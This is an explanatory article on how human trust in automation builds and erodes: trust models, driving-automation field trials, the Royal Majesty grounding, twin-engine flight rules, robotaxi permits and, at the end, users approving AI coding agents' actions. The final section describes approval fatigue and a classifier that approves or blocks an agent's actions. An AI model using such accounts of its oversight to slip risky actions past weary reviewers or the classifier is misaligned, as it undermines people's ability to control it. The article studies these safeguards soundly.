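$$T = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each success adds a fixed weight *u* to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight *v* to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the person's trust before the first trial and how firmly they hold it.

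Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three properties of trust, which Yang and colleagues call continuity, negativity bias and stabilization. Continuity means that present trust depends on previous trust, and the model has this property because each outcome adds to totals that already contain the earlier ones. Negativity bias, the stronger effect of failures, comes partly from making *v* larger than *u*. Stabilization occurs because the totals keep growing, so each new outcome changes their ratio less. If the machine's reliability is always *r*, trust approaches

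$$\frac{ru}{ru+(1-r)v}$$

wherever it started. If a failure has three times the weight of a success, trust settles at 0.75 for a machine that is right 90% of the time and at 0.97 for one that is right 99% of the time.

Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who had controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that.

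Guo and Yang's model had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's type of equation and 0.139 for Optimo, a 2015 model by Xu and Dudek. Guo and Yang had modified both of the other models to use only the machine's performance, so Optimo couldn't use the human actions it normally relies on, such as taking over from the machine.

The predictions also depended on people's ratings of how much they trusted the drones. The error was 0.059 when the model received a new rating every two trials and 0.085 when it received one every 25. A simpler method would predict that trust stays at its last reported value, which might do quite well once trust has levelled off. Guo and Yang's comparison doesn't include this method, so it's hard to say how much of the accuracy comes from the Beta model's account of successes and failures.

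### Does a long record protect trust?

Suppose an operator starts with *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, and each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3.

| Record so far | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 20 successes | 27 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 20 successes, then a failure | 27 | 6 | 0.82 |
| The same, then 27 more successes | 54 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 200 successes | 207 | 3 | 0.986 |
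| 200 successes, then a failure | 207 | 6 | 0.972 |

In this model, a single failure has very little effect on trust after a long run of successes. After 20 successes, one failure lowers trust by 8 points out of 100, and it takes 27 more successes to bring trust back to 0.90. After 200 successes, the same failure lowers it by just over 1 point.

But the small drop takes 207 more successes to undo. The failure also doubled the distance from complete trust, from 1.4% to 2.8%. If the operator treats this distance as the chance of an error, they should now expect twice as many errors. That could be a good reason to check more often, even though trust looks almost unchanged on a rating scale.

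The laboratory evidence for immunity is weak. Guo and Yang found that most people's ratings varied at first and then settled, as the model predicts. But their drones failed regularly from the start, so the study doesn't show how people react to a failure after a long perfect run.

Lee and Moray's operators had 25 faultless experimental trials before the pump first failed. After the same record, the operator in the example would have a trust of 0.91, and one failure would lower it to 0.84. Lee and Moray's equation predicts that a fault of the largest size lowers trust by about a third of the rating scale, even without any lost output. The example would need a failure weight of about 20 instead of 3 to match that drop, but only about 3.5 to match the drop from the smallest fault. A single weight for every failure is therefore too crude, and a serious failure may lower trust a lot even after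 a good record.

None of these experiments tested a failure after hundreds of consecutive successes, the case where the two formulas differ most. The weights that best predict trust in a drone that fails every few trials may not best predict trust in a machine that fails once a year.

The model's prediction also depends on which failures people notice. Guo and Yang assume that the operator learns each result as soon as the task ends, but an operator who misses an error will probably count it as a success. With the same weights, if the machine is right 90% of the time and the operator notices only half its errors, trust settles at 0.86 instead of 0.75.

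### Does the order matter?

The Beta model also implies that final trust does not depend on the order of successes and failures, because addition gives the same totals in any order. If the operator in the example sees the failure first, trust falls from 0.70 to 0.54 and then rises to 0.82 over the next 20 successes. If the failure comes last, trust rises to 0.90 and then falls to the same 0.82.

Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft experiment roughly fits this, because a failure and 20 successes nearly cancelled out whether the failure came first or last.

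Other experiments contradict the model in different directions. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, trust was lowest after a severe mistake on the last image. Holland and Neyedli's participants trusted an aid more if it started well and got worse than if it improved, even late in the experiment, when the two aids had made a similar number of errors.

In Lee and Moray's equation, the effect of older errors fades, which can explain why recent errors matter more. The equation can't explain Holland and Neyedli's result, because it predicts that an aid that has just become reliable should have the higher trust. *Human Autonomy Teaming* proposes another kind of model, based on hysteresis, in which a material's response to a force depends on its history. In this model, trust depends on its previous level and on how long a good or bad level has lasted. This could explain why a good start has a lasting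 effect, if a long period of high trust makes people slow to change their minds.

*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) tested how the order of good and bad performance affects predictions of trust. Eighty people searched a hidden grid for odd circles alongside an automated searcher. Each trial lasted 20 seconds, too short for a person to search the whole grid. The searcher then reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the odd circles it had found, depending on the searcher's colour, and people rated their trust in it from 1 to 9.

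The searcher's capability varied from trial to trial for one group and stayed the same for 21 trials at a time for the other. A model that included earlier trials worked better for the group with frequent changes. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to recent experience, but the groups also differed in how often the searcher changed its search pattern, so the effect of capability is harder to isolate.

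### How many successes make up for a failure?

In the Beta model, the number of successes needed to undo one failure is

$$n = \frac{v}{u}\times\frac{T}{1-T}$$

where *T* is trust just before the failure. The cost of a failure therefore rises steeply with trust, even if its weight stays the same.

| Trust before the failure | Successes needed with equal weights | Successes needed if a failure has three times the weight |
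|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 297 |

In Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment, a correct recommendation raised trust by about 1.5 points on average and a wrong one lowered it by about 4.3, so a failure cost roughly three successes. Trust stays level when the gains and losses balance:

$$1.5r = 4.3(1-r)$$

This gives a reliability of about 74%. Comparing trials on which people gave the same answers produces estimates of 72% and 76%, so the second digit is uncertain.

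The participants' final ratings provide a rough check on the 74% balance point. Trust ended at 56.6 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 for the 80% aid and 81.6 for the 90% aid. Beforehand, each group had averaged about 70 on a questionnaire about general trust in technology. If trust in the aid also started near 70, it fell in the first group and rose in the other two, as the balance point predicts.

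But if every success added 1.5 points, trust in the 90% aid would have risen by about 36 points over the 39 changes between ratings. Starting from 70, it would have passed 100. So either that group started much lower than 70 or its successes raised trust by less than the average. The Beta model allows for smaller increases, because successes have less effect as trust gets higher.

The same formula helps explain why a failure took about 20 successes to undo in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues' participants finished with an average trust of about 0.71. At that level, needing three successes to undo a failure implies that the failure had only 1.2 times the weight of a success. Manzey and colleagues' students had fairly high trust after training with an aid that never failed. If their trust was 0.9, a failure with 2.2 times the weight of a success would take 20 successes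 to undo. If their trust was 0.8, the failure would need five times the weight of a success to take that many.

So higher trust could explain part of the difference. Failures probably also had more weight in the spacecraft experiment, where they were rarer and more serious.

### Comparison with an ideal learner

An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a belief about the machine's reliability and updates it by Bayes' rule after each result. If the machine's reliability never changes and its results are independent, a learner whose starting belief is a Beta distribution adds 1 to *a* for each success and 1 to *b* for each failure. Guo and Yang's model therefore matches this ideal learner when both weights equal 1. In the example, this learner's trust would fall from 0.90 to 0.87 after the failure, instead of to 0.82, and return to 0.90 after 9 successes.

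Even the ideal learner reacts more to a failure than to a success whenever trust is above 0.5. At 0.75, a failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it. The three-to-one ratio in Yang and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't by itself show that people overreact to failures.

Their final ratings are better evidence of overreaction. An ideal learner who started with *a* = 7 and *b* = 3 would have finished the 40 trials at 70, 78 and 86 for the three aids, but people finished at about 57, 74 and 82. A failure would need about 1.4 to 2.0 times the weight of a success to produce these ratings, which is a fairly mild bias. This assumes that people use the trust scale to report how reliable they think the aid is, and they may not. In the drone experiment, people rated perceived reliability and trust separately.

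If a machine might change, a failure should still sharply lower an ideal learner's trust, even after a long run of successes. Suppose a machine normally fails once in 1,000 occasions, but on each occasion there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that it develops a permanent fault and starts failing half the time. After a long run of successes, the chance that it has this fault is only about 0.2%. One failure raises that chance to about 50%, because a faulty machine is so much more likely to fail. The learner's estimate of the chance that the machine will work next time drops from 99.8% to about 75%, however long the run of successes was.

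Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes a machine's ability stays constant, but a machine can wear out or receive new software. *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* keeps the Beta distribution but adds functions for forgetting and drift. A simple form of forgetting would shrink *a* and *b* by 2% before each update. With the example's weights, a failure after a very long run of successes would then lower trust from almost 1 to 0.94, and an even longer run would barely reduce the drop.

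Gao and Lee's model includes a different kind of forgetting. Whenever the automation's performance is visible, the operator's belief about it moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its true capability, and trust follows that belief with a delay. When the operator can't see how the automation performs, the belief drifts back to where it started. An operator who switches a pump to manual after a fault might therefore regain some trust in the automation without seeing it work again. An operator whose trust came from a long good record could also lose some of it during a period of manual control.

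### Different people, tasks and teams

Guo and Yang also sorted their participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" gave ratings that followed the model closely, "oscillators" gave ratings that rose and fell a lot, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Four of the 39 people almost always gave very low ratings, so an average curve would poorly predict how another success would affect their trust.

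These types partly reflect the method, since Guo and Yang sorted people by the model's error in predicting their ratings as well as by their average trust. Someone might look like an oscillator because the model omits something they were responding to. The name "Bayesian decision maker" also gives people in that group too much credit, because the model usually gave failures more weight than successes, which an ideal learner would not do.

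In a driving experiment described by Dekarske and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2021) grouped people as "skeptical" or "confident" based on part of their session, then used a separate model for each group to predict their trust. This may be more practical than fitting a new formula to every person, but it still requires some record of how each person responds. Dekarske and colleagues instead rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest and highest became the ends of the scale. This makes changes easier to compare between people, but it removes the difference between someone whose ratings vary from 2 to 4 and someone whose ratings vary from 7 to 9.

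Other models let the effect of an outcome depend on the task. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) models a robot that clears a table while a person watches and can step in. Each kind of event has its own coefficients, so the robot picking up a water bottle can affect trust differently from the person stepping in to save a wine glass. This avoids the Beta model's assumption that all successes are alike, but it requires enough data to estimate the coefficients for each kind of event.

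People can also learn about a machine from each other. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams with several people and robots. When one person tells another how much they trust a robot, the listener compares this with their own trust and adjusts their own, even if they haven't seen the robot work. The model assumes that teammates report their trust honestly and can express it as a single number.

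In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee question the usual assumption that a team's trust will converge, because the studies behind it typically last only hours or days. On a long space mission, a small early difference might instead lead to a quite different level of trust.

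## What happens over months and years of real use

Most of the ratings behind these formulas came from sessions of a few hours, with no real danger. In ordinary use, people work with the same machine for months or years, and it may fail only once in that time. Researchers who study real use have less control over events and often have no trust ratings. Much of their evidence is therefore about what people do.

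### A month with partial automation

Partial automation steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) studied ten volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The researchers came from the insurer-funded American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The car had adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which also steers.

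The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel. With cruise control alone, they did so about as often as in manual driving, or less.

The size of the change is less certain. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month with Pilot Assist. IIHS later found errors in its video coding and raised the figure to more than three times. In the correction, IIHS also reported that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the start.

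The figure of 17 may belong to a different comparison. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed an updated version of the same drivers' data. In the second fortnight, the odds of driving with both hands off the wheel were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. The odds with Pilot Assist were about 10 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first. Hands-free driving was still uncommon, rising from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist.

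*Rinse and repeat* also added two groups, for a total of 29 drivers. The table shows how much of their time on major highways they spent on distracting activities such as eating or holding a phone.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the original ten) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
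| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

Groups A and B started cautiously. They were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, but more distracted with it in the next two. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the beginning.

The last column is a reason for caution. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes of the analysed driving in the second fortnight, so its 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. A few long meals eaten while driving could account for that. For group A, the estimated odds of distraction were about three times as high with Pilot Assist, but the confidence interval ran from a slight fall to an elevenfold rise.

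Hours of use may matter more than weeks of access. Group C's drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours in the first fortnight, compared with about 16 minutes for group A in the whole month. These figures leave out slow driving, minor roads and unclear video. Group C may have gone through the same cautious stage too quickly for a comparison of fortnights to show it. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that heavy use in conditions where the system works well may have led to distraction sooner.

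But group C also differed in other ways, any of which could have made its drivers less cautious. The researchers had recruited them for their heavy highway use, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas groups A and B heard more about its limitations. The cars had also received two software updates by then.

Across the groups, the odds of using either kind of automation were about 10% lower in the second fortnight, so the trial doesn't support the simple story that people use automation more as their trust grows. Groups A and C also became more distracted when driving manually, perhaps because they were getting used to the car or the cameras. The clearest change in groups A and B was in how much attention they gave the road while Pilot Assist was on.

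### Learning the limits of a reminder

Carmakers try to prevent this with attention reminders. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot, the car's partial automation, measured the turning force on the steering wheel to check whether the driver was holding it. If the force was too low, Autopilot displayed a silent reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

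Drivers triggered 3,858 alerts in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. Between the first week and the fourth, they learned to respond before the alerts became unpleasant. The estimated rate of reminders that ended at the silent stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of alerts that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5.

The drivers had not become more attentive. Around the silent reminders, the share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) adds that they also looked away from the road more during these periods. As the month went on, they took their hands off again sooner after an alert.

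The reminders were a poor measure of attention. About half came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. A driver could also stop an alert by nudging the wheel with a knee. Experience therefore taught drivers how to stop the alerts rather than when Autopilot might need their help.

Four drivers ignored the alerts long enough to lose Autopilot for the rest of a trip. This happened 16 times, 12 of them to the same driver. The number fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, so the penalty may have worked, but with so few people it is hard to separate its effect from one driver's habits.

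A car's design may also affect whether drivers step in. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers who were used to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or hold the wheel in difficult situations than drivers who were used to sharing the steering. People choose their own cars, though, so some of the difference may have existed before they bought them.

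### Trusting a system that almost never acts

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in fighter jets predicts the aircraft's path and, if a crash into the ground is imminent, takes over and pulls the aircraft up. Most pilots will never need it, so they can't build trust in it by watching it succeed repeatedly.

Pilots can notice when a collision avoidance system interferes without good reason. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that test pilots' trust depended partly on a design that avoided these nuisance activations. An uneventful flight is therefore a success in that the system left the pilot alone, but it provides no evidence that the system would have worked in an emergency.

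Pilots also hear about emergencies that others survived. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a field study of pilots' trust and reports that the system had been credited with saving its first F-16 from a crash, in Syria. Pilots throughout an air force can hear about one such rescue, whereas participants in most laboratory studies know only what happened to them.

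Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. After the first year, pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, but they remained somewhat sceptical. They tended to blame its faults on hardware. They may be right, but this explanation also means a fault need not lower their trust in the whole system. If pilots always explain faults this way, they could miss a software problem.

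Long-term studies of trust in aircraft that fly themselves are still rare. Wang (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. The analysis applies existing models of trust to normal autonomous flight, so it is more useful for describing how trust might change over a long programme than how crews respond to a serious failure.

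### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, Lee and See's example of misuse, shows what can happen when a system fails after years of good service. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage from testimony, the ship's records and tests of its equipment.

The ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" on a small display. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, and it kept steering by the estimated position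 while the wind and sea pushed the ship west.

The ship was off course for about a day and a half. At 22:25 on 10 June, it ran aground on a shoal 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

The crew had learned from experience that the GPS was accurate and that its failures were obvious. They had normally used it to guide the autopilot during the ship's three years in service. It sometimes gave unreliable positions for a few minutes, but when it did, the map on the radar screen jumped about and a loud alarm usually sounded. Some months before the accident, the cruise line moved the antenna to reduce these episodes, and the crew complained about them much less afterwards.

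The earlier failures had led officers to rely on the alarm, but this time it could not have sounded. It sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning were more than 200 metres apart. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and compass data, so they matched even though both were wrong.

The NTSB concluded that the officers may have thought 3½ years of reliable GPS had made it unnecessary to compare two independent sources of position. The ship had a second source, a radio navigation system called Loran-C, which showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS during the voyage, but investigators concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship ran aground, said he regarded Loran-C only as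 a backup in case the GPS failed.

The crew still carried out other checks that had lost their value. The master required officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. When he visited the bridge, he compared the chart with the electronic map, which also used the GPS, so the comparison could not reveal a GPS error.

The depth alarm didn't help either. Officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship, but on this voyage it was set to 0, the setting used in harbours to keep it from sounding continually. At the normal setting, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

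The officers could also have checked the ship's position by looking outside. On the evening of the accident, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but the GPS showed the ship on course, so he accepted it as the buoy he expected.

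The second officer never saw the next buoy, but when the master asked, he said that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Before the master asked, lookouts had told the second officer about red lights that aren't normally visible from the shipping lanes, and they later reported blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action.

The GPS's long record seems to have affected even the second officer's behaviour, though he hadn't experienced that record himself. He had joined the ship only on 1 May 1995 and had been standing watch alone for less than three weeks, but he had learned the ship's routines from colleagues who had watched the GPS work for 3½ years. Formal training might have challenged those routines, but the officers had learned to use the bridge system only on the job.

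The autopilot manufacturer's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, but also poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to respond to several signs that the ship was off course.

### What accident reports cannot show

An accident report can explain how people missed a failure, and a controlled experiment may be too simple to reproduce how that happened. But investigators look mainly at voyages that ended badly, so they don't know how many other crews had stopped using Loran-C and arrived safely, or how many noticed a loose antenna cable within the hour.

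If crews skipped the cross-check on 80% of voyages and skipping it made no difference to safety, it would still be missing in about 80% of accidents. To find out whether cross-checks prevent accidents, researchers would also need to know how often crews do them on ordinary voyages. Field trials are useful because they record trips on which nothing goes wrong.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Someone who knows the ship is near Nantucket will immediately see what the red lights mean, but an officer who thinks it is 17 miles farther east may not. The evidence of lapsed checks is stronger because much of it, such as the wrong setting on the depth alarm, doesn't depend on knowing how the voyage ended.

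### When manual skill fades

Long use can also make people worse at the job they have handed over. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers needed much the same skills.

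*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) suggests that doctors' skills could decline quickly. The study examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for highlighting possible growths in the bowel. Doctors used the system for some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after.

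Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 10). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Critics pointed out that other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may miss more growths. He also doubted that people with decades of experience would lose their skill in three months. The patients before and after may have differed too, since the study was observational.

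Another possibility is that the doctors could still find growths but had stopped looking as carefully. That lapse in attention might disappear faster than a real loss of skill once the AI was gone. Patients are worse off either way, but the difference matters for deciding whether doctors need retraining or just regular work without the aid. The study can't show which happened.

Lost skill can keep people relying on a machine after their trust in it falls, because they compare the machine's ability with their own. Gao and Lee's formula illustrates this by comparing trust with self-confidence, with a slight lean towards automation. If an operator's trust is 0.8 and self-confidence is 0.7, on scales from 0 to 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the operator will use automatic control.

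| What happens next | Trust | Self-confidence | Chance of automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust falls, but self-confidence doesn't | 0.6 | 0.7 | 49% |
| Both fall | 0.6 | 0.5 | 73% |

In the second case, the operator has lost a good deal of trust in the machine but is just as likely to use it. This is true only if operators notice that they have become worse at manual control. An operator who doesn't notice may switch to manual after a failure and perform badly, which could be the more dangerous outcome.

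An organisation can become dependent on a machine even if its members don't. If it stops training people to do the work by hand, or employs fewer people who can, it may have to keep using the machine whatever anyone thinks of it.

### Flying farther on two engines

Regulators also respond to a good record, but by changing what a machine or its operator is allowed to do. The rules for twin-engine airliners are an example, although they concern engine reliability more than automation.

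In 1953, American rules restricted two-engine airliners to routes where a suitable airport was always within 60 minutes' flight on one engine. Jet engines later proved far more reliable than the piston engines of that time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing flights up to 120 minutes away in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988. In 2007, it issued general rules for flights beyond 180 minutes. The table shows the highest rate of in-flight engine shutdowns that those rules allow across the world fleet.

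| Distance from an airport, in flying time on one engine | First general FAA provision | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours in the 2007 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 |
| More than 180 minutes | 2007 | 0.01 |

These limits correspond to one shutdown per 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 engine-hours. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline also normally needed about a year of experience at 120 minutes before it could fly at 180. In 2011, the FAA approved some versions of the Boeing 777 for 330 minutes, 26 years after it first allowed 120.

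This system works because the FAA can learn from failures that do little harm. An aircraft can land safely on one engine, so the FAA can count single-engine shutdowns without waiting for crashes. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that the remaining engine also stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000, if the two failures are independent.

That condition doesn't always hold. In 2001, a fuel leak stopped both engines of an Air Transat Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the crew glided to a landing in the Azores. A record of single shutdowns is weak evidence about causes that can affect both engines, so the rules also cover matters such as maintenance, fuel and fire protection.

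The FAA didn't always wait for years of service. In 1995 it approved the Boeing 777 to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, before the aircraft had carried a paying passenger. Boeing had designed and tested the 777 for such routes and had learned from earlier twin-engine aircraft. In Lee and See's terms, the FAA was relying partly on evidence of process while evidence of performance was still limited.

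### Robotaxi permits in California

California expanded driverless taxis' authority in smaller steps. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether companies may test and deploy the cars, while the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares. The DMV began permitting tests with a safety driver in 2014. In October 2018, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, received the first permit to test without a safety driver.

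In June 2022, Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only in part of the city, at night and at up to 30 miles an hour. In August 2023, the commission let both companies charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

Cruise lost its authority much faster. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

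The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. In particular, it said Cruise hadn't initially shown officials the video of the car dragging the woman. Lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to show the full video but had internet trouble, and that they hadn't told officials about the dragging. A regulator that depends on a company for evidence has to doubt the whole record if it thinks the company is withholding failures, and better software alone wouldn't resolve that doubt.

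Waymo kept its permits, so the regulators didn't treat Cruise's failure as a failure of all driverless cars. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and its Los Angeles service that November. By early 2026, it was also providing driverless rides in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and Miami.

Waymo took almost five years to go from its first driverless testing permit to citywide paid service in San Francisco. In the laboratory, trust can settle within minutes, as it did among Jieun Lee's students. But a permit, unlike a trust rating, exposes the public to risk. Regulators also need far more evidence than a few successful runs to tell a machine that rarely fails from one that fails somewhat more often.

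Users can quickly stop supervising a machine effectively, long before a slow permit process allows it to work unsupervised. Volvo required the drivers in the IIHS trial to supervise Pilot Assist throughout the month, but groups A and B were paying it much less attention by the second fortnight.

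## How people have extended authority to AI agents

A robotaxi company needs a regulator's permission to remove the safety driver, but someone using an AI agent on their own computer can often stop supervising it by changing a setting. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running programs, editing files or sending messages. The user describes a goal and the agent chooses the steps. Coding agents commonly ask the user's permission before some of these steps. The answers to these permission prompts determine the agent's authority, and the companies that sell agents can count them across huge numbers of sessions.

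### Auto-approval in Claude Code

Some of the most detailed figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026. The paper examined how people's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval.

Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

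The longest turns got longer too. In late September, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, though this figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the increase came from a few ambitious uses rather than typical ones.

### Is this accumulated trust?

Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests that users steadily come to trust Claude more, though it acknowledges that some may have been changing a default they never liked. Finding a setting shouldn't take hundreds of sessions, so dislike of the default probably explains only part of the rise.

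Another possibility is that less trusting users were more likely to leave. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the auto-approvers and 15 of the others are still using Claude Code after 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate has doubled from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their mind.

There must have been a good deal of selection of this kind. Anthropic published the study five months after the earliest of these users could have signed up, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions, found that when a session ran into trouble, users who seemed to be novices at the task abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Those figures cover abandoned sessions, not users who quit the product,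 but people who often abandon sessions seem more likely to quit.

Better models could also explain the rise, because users often had a newer model in their later sessions. Anthropic counters that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas better models alone should have made them jump with each release. However, people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out the jumps. The newsletter Latent Space also noted that the longest turns recovered from their January dip when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6.

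These figures depend on who is using the product. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users, along with a shift from holiday projects to ordinary work, may have caused the dip by shortening the longest turns.

Trust probably explains some of the rise in auto-approval. To find out how much, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and see whether they turn auto-approval on after a run of successes and off after a failure. Anthropic's averages can't show this. The company was also studying its own product, using private usage records, and it has a commercial interest in people being comfortable with agents that work alone.

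### Approval fatigue and automatic approval

People may also stop reading permission prompts because they are tired of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. In usage records, it can look just like growing trust, since the user keeps clicking "approve" in both cases.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Most of the individual actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate for them doesn't prove that users were careless.

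An experiment described in the same post gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The drop from 17% to 5% may also be partly due to differences between people, if those who clicked through prompts quickly had seen more of them before the dangerous one appeared. But even 17% is low for a safeguard that depends on people noticing dangerous commands.

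Anthropic's solution was to have an automated classifier handle most approvals. In what it calls auto mode, the classifier checks each action, allows those that seem safe and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

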